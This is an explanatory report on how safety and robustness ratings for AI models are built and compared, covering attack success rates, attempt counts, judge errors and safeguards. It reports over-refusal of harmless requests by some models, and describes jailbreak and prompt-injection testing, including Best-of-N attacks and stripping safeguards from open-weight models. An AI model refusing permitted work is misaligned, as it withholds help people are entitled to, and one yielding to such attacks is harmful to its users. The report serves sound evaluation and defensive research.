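# Safety and robustness ratings for machine-learning systems: how they are built and whether different suppliers' scores can be compared

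## What a safety or robustness rating is

A safety or robustness rating is a number or grade that summarises how a machine-learning system performed in a set of safety or robustness tests. Most of the tests are inputs chosen because they might cause a failure, such as a request for help with a crime, a question with a built-in prejudice, or a photograph altered so that software misclassifies it. The rater is the organisation that designs the tests and publishes the result. Ratings exist for image classifiers and for the language models behind chat assistants.

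The same model can look safe on one rating and unsafe on another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists several scores from May 2026 for Grok 4.3, a language model from xAI. On HELM Safety, a suite of five tests from Stanford University, Grok 4.3 scores 0.87 out of 1, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scores 0.91 on HarmBench, the part of the suite that covers harmful requests. On Agent Red Teaming, which the Center for AI Safety reports on its public dashboard, lower scores are better, and Grok 4.3 scores 90.1, compared with 41.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

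Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the raters tested the model. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM Safety gives the model each harmful request directly, whereas the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests. In Agent Red Teaming, testers attack a model that is working as an agent, carrying out tasks with some independence. They use malicious requests and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that the agent reads). A model can refuse a direct request and still comply under attack, so both scores may be correct.

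### From one test to a grade

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a test leads to a grade. Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant, and a rater wants to know how well it resists attempts to extract other customers' data. The rater first specifies exactly what is being tested, called the system under test: the model version, its settings, its system prompt (the bank's standing instructions, placed ahead of every conversation) and any safeguards (filters or monitors around the model that block harmful inputs or outputs). If the bank changes any of these, it has a different system under test.

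The rater then writes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, may do and may spend. Here the attacker is an outsider with an ordinary account who cannot see the system prompt and gets three tries at each goal. One of the 200 goals is to obtain another customer's home address. The assistant declines on the first try. On the second, the attacker rewords the request, and the assistant gives the street but no house number. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether that counts as a failure. This rater uses a model and has instructed it to count any part of an address, so it marks the goal as achieved.

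In all, the judge marks 30 of the 200 goals as achieved. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts, so here it is 15%. If the rater had counted only first tries, 12 goals would have qualified and the ASR would have been 6%.

The rater mainly wants to know the true failure rate over everything such an attacker might try. Statisticians call this rate the estimand, and the 15% measured on these 200 goals is an estimate of it. Even if the goals are a fair random sample, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 10% to 20%. The judge also makes errors. Suppose staff reread all 200 results and find 25 real failures, of which the judge had flagged 20. The judge had also flagged 10 of the 175 acceptable results. Its true positive rate is then 20/25, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 10/175, or about 6%.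 The two kinds of error partly cancel, so the measured rate is 15% when the real rate on these goals is 12.5%.

The rater subtracts the measured 15 from 100 to get a sub-score of 85, and does the same for two other sets of tests. The assistant fulfilled 6 of 300 plainly harmful requests (2%), which gives 98, and declined 20 of 100 harmless ones (20%), which gives 80. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal, and raters who penalise it prevent a system from earning a perfect rating by refusing everything. The rater then weights the three sub-scores, adds them up to get a composite score, and uses fixed boundaries to convert that score into a letter.

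| Sub-score | Weight | Three tries per goal | First try only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to data extraction | 50% | 85 | 94 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 30% | 98 | 98 |
| Answering of harmless requests | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Composite score | | 87.9 | 92.4 |
| Grade (A from 90, B from 80) | | B | A |

The assistant behaved identically in both columns, and its grade rose from B to A only because the counting rule changed. Instead of using fixed boundaries, some raters grade other systems relative to a reference model's result, so choosing a different reference model can also change the grade.

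Averaging can hide a low score on one part of a rating. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Grok-4, an earlier xAI model, at 0.84 on HELM Safety. Its HarmBench sub-score was only 0.40, but the other four sub-scores, all between 0.92 and 0.97, pulled the average up. The institute also listed the model at 0.40 on AIR-Bench, a Stanford-hosted test of whether models refuse requests that regulations or company policies rule out.

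A rating also depends on which results the rater leaves out of the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.87 on HELM Safety in May 2026 equals the mean of four of its five sub-scores. The fifth, from a multiple-choice test of social bias, appears in the table as 0.00, and including it would lower the mean to 0.70. Random guessing would score above zero on such a test, so the 0.00 is probably due to a technical fault, and leaving it out is defensible. But Grok 4.3's 0.87 includes that test, and a buyer who sees the two equal scores has no reason to suspect that they average different sets of tests.

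### Safety and robustness

Robustness means that a system's behaviour stays the same when its inputs change, whether by chance (a typing error, a blurred photograph) or because an attacker has altered them. Safety means that the system does not behave harmfully. If an assistant recommends the same dangerous dose of a medicine however the patient words the question, it is robust but unsafe. Grok 4.3's scores show the opposite pattern, with few harmful answers to plain requests but little resistance to attack.

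MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds benchmarks, has measured this gap. It applies one grading rubric to a model's responses under normal conditions and again under jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the model's restrictions. None of the 39 models tested had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. Some drop is expected because the attacks are designed to cause failures, so the size of the drop is more useful to someone choosing a model.

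A model that refuses too many requests can still score well on a safety test. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 0.94 on AIR-Bench in the 2026 index, the highest of the eight models with a score. It also has the lowest score of the eight, 0.46, on XSTest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page explains that the test pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. AIR-Bench rewards refusal and contains no harmless requests, so over-refusal would explain both results. But it may not be the full explanation, because GLM 5.1 has only 0.80 on HarmBench, and a model that refused nearly everything would probably score higher.

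Neither kind of score measures injuries or losses. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a hazard, which is a source or situation with the potential for harm, from the harm itself. Tests of this sort count hazardous responses and don't measure what a person would have done with them.

### Models, deployed systems and companies

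HELM Safety rates models on their own. For example, Stanford runs its XSTest portion without a system prompt, so the score is weak evidence about how the same model behaves in a bank's assistant, where the bank adds its own instructions and filters. A rating of a deployed system covers the model, instructions and filters together, and it goes out of date when the bank changes any of them.

The security company F5 scores both individual models and whole AI systems. Its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) is a composite score for a model's overall security. Its Agentic Resistance Score, from 0 to 100, is based on tests in which autonomous attack agents try to compromise a system and extract personal data from connected stores. The research non-profit FAR.AI focuses on safeguards and uses a different unit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much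 it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

Company ratings depend less directly on test results. For the AI Safety Index, a panel of seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, only four of which are collections of benchmark scores. Others cover whistleblowing policy and engagement with legislation, for example. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.6 Max has the highest HELM Safety score in the index, 0.98, but the company has a D-. The grade does not contradict the model's score, because it rates the company's conduct.

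Ratings are easy to confuse with the severity scores that security teams also use. The best known, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), scores a single software flaw from 0 to 10 (most severe) according to how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage would follow. It does not measure how many other flaws the product has or how often attacks on it succeed. A rating summarises many attempts against one system, but may ignore severity. F5 objects to plain attack success rates because they give the same weight to an attack that opens a bicycle lock and one that compromises nuclear launch codes. CASI therefore distinguishes simple attacks from complex ones and accounts for the least effort a successful attack needs.

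### Who issues ratings and who uses them

Academic groups such as Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which produces HELM Safety, publish ratings partly because they are dissatisfied with what others disclose. *HELM Safety* (2024) criticized outside safety evaluations as often opaque, citing the UK AI Safety Institute, which had reported results for five models without naming them. Ratings also come from industry consortia such as MLCommons, which produces the AILuminate benchmarks; security vendors such as F5; industry associations such as the Cloud Security Alliance, whose AI safety initiative announced the RiskRubric report cards; and advocacy institutes such as the Future of Life Institute.

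Most of these raters have some stake in the outcome. F5 sells the attack testing that it uses for its leaderboards. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* names Anthropic, Google, Meta's research arm and OpenAI as participants in the working group behind AILuminate, and all four build the type of model that AILuminate tests. One of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. These interests are a reason to want methods that an outsider can check, though they don't make the ratings wrong.

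People use ratings to make different decisions. Vidgen and colleagues designed their benchmark for three groups: developers who want to build safer models that remain useful, firms that must decide which model to buy or integrate and whether to add filters, and the standards bodies and regulators who set requirements. Security teams at the buying firms need something quicker. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, describes engineers waiting while security leaders try to decide whether they can trust a model with their data and customers, and offers a letter grade as a way to end the delay. A letter grade suits that purpose but is less suitable for a regulator, who may have to defend the line between a B and a C.

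### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article covers both senses of robustness. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The attacks listed in paragraph 5 include manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

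Article 15 does not prescribe a score, threshold or test. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a robustness metric. The Commission's role in measurement is to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". A provider therefore needs evidence that its system is robust enough, and a rating could be part of that evidence, but no particular grade guarantees compliance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and in those of Article 55, on general-purpose AI models.

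The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, postponed it, partly because of delays in preparing technical standards, according to the preamble. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

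### Does a rating repeat, and can it be compared?

In July 2026 F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a CASI score of 16.25, the lowest among the latest flagship models. In August it gave the same model 70.28. The two scores don't show whether the model, the attacks or the scoring changed. F5 says that its library of attacks grows by more than 10,000 prompts a month, so the August test may well have differed from the July one. A buyer who rejected Grok 4.3 in July would want to know CASI's repeatability, which is whether the same rater gets the same result when it tests the same system again.

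Two scores are comparable if a difference between them supports a claim about a difference between the systems. A buyer with a CASI score for one model and a HELM Safety score for another has no obvious way to tell which is safer. One remedy is to relate the two scales through an anchor model, a fixed model that both raters score. Grok 4.3 has a score from each, but its score on one of the scales moved 54 points in a month, so it is of little use as an anchor. Buyers therefore need to know whether a rating is repeatable before they can judge whether it is comparable with another supplier's.

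## Deciding what is tested, against which attacker, and with how many tries

Before running any tests, a rater has to decide which system to test, which harms and prompts to include, what knowledge and resources the attacker has, and how to count repeated attempts. These choices determine whether the result is comparable with another rater's.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates (ASRs). They treat an ASR as an estimate of a target quantity (an estimand, as in the bank example). To fix that quantity, the threat model must specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker has, how common each goal is, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information.

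Comparing two ASRs is then sound if their target quantities are comparable, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and if each ASR validly measures its own target quantity. They illustrate conceptual coherence with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three. These figures do not show that the new treatment is better, because they cover different periods, and enrolling more patients would not fix that. The researchers, who all work for Microsoft, argue that published comparisons of ASRs often contain a mismatch of this kind.

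### The system under test

The same model can be part of systems that behave differently, so its name alone doesn't identify what was tested. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat site, than through the programming interface with no system prompt, because the site's system prompt contains safety instructions.

The instructions around a model can greatly change its score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes sending 49 malicious prompts, ten times each, to Claude Code, a coding agent. Opus 4.5 refused 77.8% of them, and the older Opus 4.1 refused 48.16%. When Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt and a reminder to check whether any file the agent opens is malicious, the rates rose to 97.35% and 84.29%. The gap between the two models narrowed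 from 30 percentage points to 13, so the measured improvement from one version to the next also depends on these instructions.

Results also depend on settings such as extended thinking, which users can switch on to have the model work through a problem at length before it responds. When Opus 4.5 operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts at each goal achieved 28.6% of their goals with extended thinking off and none with it on. Anthropic found the reverse for Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of tool use, where attackers succeeded in 21.7% of cases with extended thinking and 14.8% without it. The company could not find out why, because the security firm Gray Swan, which ran the benchmark, keeps the scenarios secret. Testing with extended thinking off therefore does not always give the worst case, and a rater who tests only one setting should at least name it.

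The same model's resistance to attack can also vary widely between kinds of work. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in Anthropic's coding test, even when attackers had 200 attempts at each goal. In the computer-use test, with extended thinking on, attackers achieved 78.6% of their goals.

### Harms and prompts

Choosing which harms to test starts with deciding who the attacker is. The attacker is the user in a test of misuse, but a third party in a test of indirect prompt injection, where the user is innocent. Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, on which Grok 4.3 did so badly, covers both.

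Counting attacks by the user together with indirect prompt injection can change a score a great deal. In November 2025, Anthropic published a chart showing that attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 63.0% of cases within 100 attempts. Three months later, in its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 with the same number of attempts. The later figure covers only indirect prompt injection, while the earlier one probably also included attacks by the user. This difference may not explain the whole drop, because Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors in the meantime.

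The rater then needs prompts that represent those harms. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. Chu's team took 16 categories from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and wrote ten prompts for each. Each category therefore counts for a sixteenth of the overall rate, however serious or trivial the harm.

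Many of the prompts were harmless. Those in the adult-content category include requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. A model can answer both without violating any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. In the political category, Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

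This breaks the second condition, valid measurement, because the test counts an answer to a harmless question as a successful attack. The original results already contained a warning sign. With no jailbreak and only one try, models complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts, and with 80% or more in some categories. When plain requests succeed that often, the rater should reread the prompts before concluding that the models are unsafe.

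Prompts can also be too easy to refuse. Opus 4.5 refused every malicious request in one of Anthropic's coding tests, and the weakest of the four models listed refused 96%. Anthropic calls that test saturated and is working on harder cases. Gray Swan's benchmark, by contrast, uses a subset of the attacks that expert testers submitted to its public arena, selected because they had worked on several models. The resulting attack success rate measures how well a model resists strong, known attacks, and is probably higher than a random sample of attacks would give. It is useful to a buyer who wants to know how a model holds up against skilled attackers, but it is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

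### The attacker's knowledge and budget

An attacker has an advantage if they can practise on the target model instead of developing attacks on another model and hoping they transfer. Being able to see why an attempt failed and adjust the next one also gives an advantage over using a fixed list of prompts. Researchers who test image classifiers had to learn this too. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. For several tests it uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that keeps improving its attacks on a model.

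Even an adaptive attacker can be too weak. In the computer-use test, Shade achieved none of its goals against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, and VentureBeat reported "complete resistance in computer use". Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of the attacker. Against the same model, again with extended thinking and no safeguards, the stronger version achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts. The original 0% therefore mostly reflected the weakness of the first attacker.

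Every 200-attempt rate that Anthropic gives for computer use is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test has only 14 goals. If so, the rate rose from 0 out of 14 to 11 out of 14, a jump too large to be plausibly explained by chance. But 0 out of 14 would have been weak evidence of safety even with a good attacker, because it is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

The 78.6% figure also doesn't predict what will happen to users. Anthropic points out that the stronger attacker was tuned to Claude models, that the model could always find the planted instructions, and that the scenarios were simple, all of which make an attack easier than it would usually be in practice. Anthropic also ran its older models against the new attacker, so Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have scores on the same test, which is what matters most for a rating.

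Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in coding. For Opus 4.8, a later model, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts in coding succeeded, again with Shade as the attacker and extended thinking on. Either the newer model is less resistant or Shade has improved, and readers cannot tell which from two rates published months apart.

### Counting the attempts

As in the bank example, allowing more tries at each goal is enough to raise an ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which proposed jailbreaking models by changing only the settings that control how a model picks its words. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, this method had an ASR of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an established method that uses a computer search to find a string of characters to add to the prompt. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

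The two methods got different numbers of tries. For the new method, the team drew eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model then picked the response most likely to be harmful for the judge to assess. For the established method, the team ran 500 steps of the search, kept the final string, and generated a single response. In effect, 0.89 is an estimate of how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, whereas 0.31 is an estimate for a single response.

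A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each response to a certain prompt has a probability *p* of being harmful, and the responses are independent. One response is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* responses are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The probability of at least one harmful response is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If *p* is 0.01 and *K* is 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or 0.98, so a model that gives a harmful response once in a hundred tries will almost certainly count as beaten on that prompt.

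The new method may be better or worse than the old one. Comparing 0.89 with 0.31 can't show which, because the two numbers estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would test 392 of the 500 strings produced during the search and count a success if any of them worked.

They also repeated the settings experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, using the same 100 prompts and 49 responses per prompt at each combination of settings. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings when they counted one response per prompt. When they instead counted a prompt as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose as they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

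The rate of at least one success in 49 responses can rise while the one-response rate stays flat. Suppose that at a low temperature the model always complies with two of ten prompts and never with the other eight. Both rates are then 0.2. If at a high temperature it complies with each of the ten a fifth of the time, the one-response rate is still 0.2, but nearly every prompt will produce at least one harmful response in 49. The real change was similar but less extreme. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

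If repetition alone raises the attack success rate (ASR) so much, a sophisticated attack has to do better than repeated plain requests. Chu and colleagues allowed about 50 tries for each of 17 jailbreak methods but sent the plain requests in their baseline only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature and got an ASR of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had a reported ASR of 0.88 on that model, and most were below 0.6.

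The 0.83 comes from a different judge than the one Chu and colleagues used, although the researchers expect the two judges to agree on most responses. The prompts also include questions about dating apps, so the figure is a poor measure of how dangerous Llama 2 is. It is more useful as a baseline for attacks on the same prompts, and it suggests that much of those attacks' apparent skill was due to repeated tries. Whether a real attacker could do the same depends on access. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can set the temperature as they like, but a customer typing into a bank's chat window usually cannot.

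The right number of tries therefore depends on the threat model. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign, which reaches millions of people once each, with a state attacker that tries thousands of variations on one target. A single-attempt rate suits the first case and a many-attempt rate the second. If the bank in the earlier example locks an account after three suspicious messages, a rate for 200 attempts overstates what an account holder can do, unless they have many accounts.

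### One model at one, ten and a hundred attempts

Some raters publish results for several numbers of tries instead of choosing one. Anthropic's launch chart for Opus 4.5 showed an attack success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). The figures come from Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

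If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of succeeding, the formula would predict about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The first prediction is close to the measured rate, but the second is much too high.

| Attempts | Measured | Every goal equally hard | 37% of goals out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

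The most likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others. Once an attacker has achieved an easy goal, further attempts at it don't raise the success rate, and further attempts at a very hard goal rarely succeed. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which 37% of the goals are impossible to achieve and each attempt at the others has a 7.5% chance of success. Its results closely match all three measurements.

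That explanation could be wrong even if the fit is good. A goal that an attacker achieves once in 10,000 attempts looks almost the same after a hundred attempts as one that is never achieved, so we can't tell from the figures how many goals are truly safe. The attempts may also be related. If an attacker keeps trying variations of one idea that the model reliably resists, those attempts will fail together and the success rate will rise more slowly than the formula predicts.

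In either case, a buyer cannot work out a hundred-attempt rate from a single-attempt rate, so someone has to measure it. The comparison between models also changes with the number of attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had rates of 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% on the same chart. Opus 4.5's rate was a little over a third of Gemini's with one attempt and about two thirds with a hundred.

These figures have also travelled under the wrong label. VentureBeat presents them as results from coding environments, and in a table it puts the 4.7% beside a rate of 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for o1, two OpenAI models. The figures actually come from the tool-use benchmark. Anthropic tested coding separately and reported these rates for Opus 4.5:

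| Coding test, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Extended thinking on | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Extended thinking off | 0.7% | 17.5% |

So the published table overstates the single-attempt coding rate by a factor of 7 to 16. Its GPT-5 figure comes from different testers using different attacks. The article warns that the attempt counts and success criteria differ, but a reader who sees only the row of numbers will miss this warning.

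The correct coding rates differ even more from the simple formula's predictions, which are about 45% and 75% after 200 attempts. The attacker in that test could also learn from its failures, which should have raised the measured rates. Most of the coding goals were probably very hard to achieve, and a few were much easier.

Raters can calculate two different attack success rates from the same results. In a browser test, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, 6.40% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 18.77% of scenarios. Unusually, Anthropic counted only attempts in which the model saw the planted instructions, so that a model would not look safer just because it failed to reach the right page.

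A more recent pair of figures shows how such differences can mislead a buyer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a rate of 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, which is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Sol's rate on that same benchmark is 20.0%, ten times as high, but a buyer who compared 3.77% with 2.0% would conclude that Sol is only about twice as vulnerable. With one attempt, Opus 5's rate is 0.2%.

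### With and without safeguards

A rater can test a model with or without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish both results, so that policymakers have the evidence they need to regulate. The researchers work at FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the AI Security Leaderboard. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, its summary of the paper, FAR.AI explains that tests without safeguards reveal dangerous capabilities, while tests with safeguards show whether they hold up under attack.

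Anthropic's browser test shows how much a single result can leave out. The table gives the share of the 389 scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded, with extended thinking off.

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.83% | 0.26% | 0.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.20% | 1.03% | 1.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.36% | 1.54% | 2.06% |

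With the updated safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 look equally safe, differing by two scenarios out of 389. Without safeguards, the attacker succeeds against Sonnet 4.5 in about half the scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in about a sixth. A company that uses Anthropic's own browser product can reasonably choose between them on other grounds. The results without safeguards matter much more to a company that builds its own browser agent and has no comparable safeguards. The same caution applies to Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers had no success in 129 browser scenarios, but Anthropic's claim that the model is nearly immune concerns Anthropic's own software.

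A result without safeguards can mislead in the other direction, by making a well-protected product look dangerous. It also cannot show how much over-refusal the safeguards cause. In the table, the updated safeguards let attacks through in two more scenarios than the earlier ones, a difference that may be chance. Anthropic says that the updated safeguards also raise 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. Most operators would probably accept that difference in exchange for far fewer interruptions, but they can only make that choice if the rater also publishes the false alarms.

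The benefit of safeguards also depends on the number of tries. In the computer-use test with the stronger attacker, safeguards cut the single-attempt attack success rate for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking by nearly half, from 17.8% to 9.7%. After 200 attempts, they cut it by about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. Reporting only the single-attempt rates would overstate how much the safeguards help against a persistent attacker.

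Developers protect models in several layers, so "without safeguards" can mean different things. In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, it means that the model has its full safety training and lacks only the extra protection around it. For tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic also uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack both the safeguards and the training to refuse harmful requests. The helpful-only result is closer to what a determined user could get from the model if every protection failed.

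That possibility is most realistic for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* cites a growing body of research in which people easily bypassed these models' safeguards, for example by training the models further. The toolkit measures the difference between what a model with safeguards is designed to refuse and what the underlying model can do. A rater who tests an open-weight model only with its safeguards in place assumes that the attacker won't remove them, and should state this assumption in the threat model so that readers can see it and reject it.

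## Judging whether a response is a failure

Whether a judge is right about a response depends on the rule for what counts as a failure, and raters use different rules. In the bank example, a rater who counted only full addresses as failures would have found fewer failures in the same conversations.

Raters also differ over whether to count harmful instructions that would not work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code would not run. In *MUSE* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues instead judge whether the response gives the user a harmful capability, so broken code might not count. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that jailbreak studies seldom state their rule, which makes it hard to know what a judge's reported accuracy means.

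### Kinds of judge

Researchers usually check other judges against human judgments, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Agreement is often measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which gives the full methodology behind FAR.AI's ranking, reports a kappa of 0.80 between two annotators. Wang's team reached only 0.56 on 50 responses when deciding whether a model had fully complied.

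Word matching is the easiest method to run. Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful unless the response began with a stock refusal phrase. The result is perfectly reproducible, but the method misjudges responses that avoid the phrase yet tell an attacker nothing useful, and responses that apologise and then comply.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples. Those built for content moderation detect harmful language, so they can miss a dangerous answer that is politely worded. The HarmBench classifier fits the task better because it takes both a description of the harmful behaviour and the response, and classifies whether the response is an instance of that behaviour.

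Recent judges are mostly general language models with written instructions. Some give a single overall verdict. StrongReject first checks for a refusal, then scores how specific and convincing the response is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses to attacks, StrongReject on 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the acceptable responses. JADES's developers compiled that dataset, which may have favoured their judge, but JADES also did best on 330 responses compiled by a rival judge's developers. Mu ran all the judges except HarmBench's on the same underlying model, so the results compare methods and don't show how each judge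 performs as released.

A judge can agree with people on most responses and still be poor at identifying failures. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the 330 responses. But people had labelled only 73 of them as failures, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on 78%. The published figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge flagged about 85 responses, of which about 55 were real failures. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are real failures, was 64.7%.

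### How judge errors change a score

A judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) determine how far a measured ASR is from the truth. If *a* is the true rate of failures, correctly flagged failures add TPR × *a* to the score and false alarms add FPR × (1 − *a*). On average, therefore,

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

In the bank example, *a* is 0.125, TPR is 0.80 and FPR is 0.057. The real failures contribute 0.10 and the false alarms 0.05, which gives the measured 15%.

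Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still treat them unfairly. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 0.50 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it scores one at 0.46 and the other at 0.60.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
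| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge's error rates can be calculated from its accuracy and the expected ASR. When half the responses are failures, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.80 means that TPR exceeds FPR by 0.60. The expected ASR is the average of TPR and FPR. For System B this average is 0.60, so the judge's TPR must be 0.90 and its FPR 0.30. The judge flags System B's responses at a higher rate, whether or not they are failures, so System B looks less safe.

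Judges treat systems unequally in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one based on rules and the other on GPT-4, often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. Some judges also favour responses from the model they are built on. The type of attack can also affect the judgment. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to the prompt, and a model that replies with confused or invented material may trigger false alarms. In one case, a judge flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text marker.

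False positives matter most for the safest systems. Suppose the bank's judge, with the same error rates, assesses a system with a true rate of 1%. The expected ASR is 6.5%, and only about one flag in eight is a real failure. A system that never fails would have an expected ASR of 5.7%, close enough that a rater could easily rank the two systems the wrong way round.

Repeated tries make false positives a bigger problem, because a goal usually counts as achieved if the judge flags any one of the responses. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses and its errors are independent, a system that never fails will still appear to fail on about 63% of goals after 100 tries at each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested an attack called Best-of-N, which slightly varies a prompt up to 10,000 times and keeps the response a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured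 success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the paper adjusted for false positives.

### Correcting the score

A rater who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for System B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal 0.50, so the false difference disappears.

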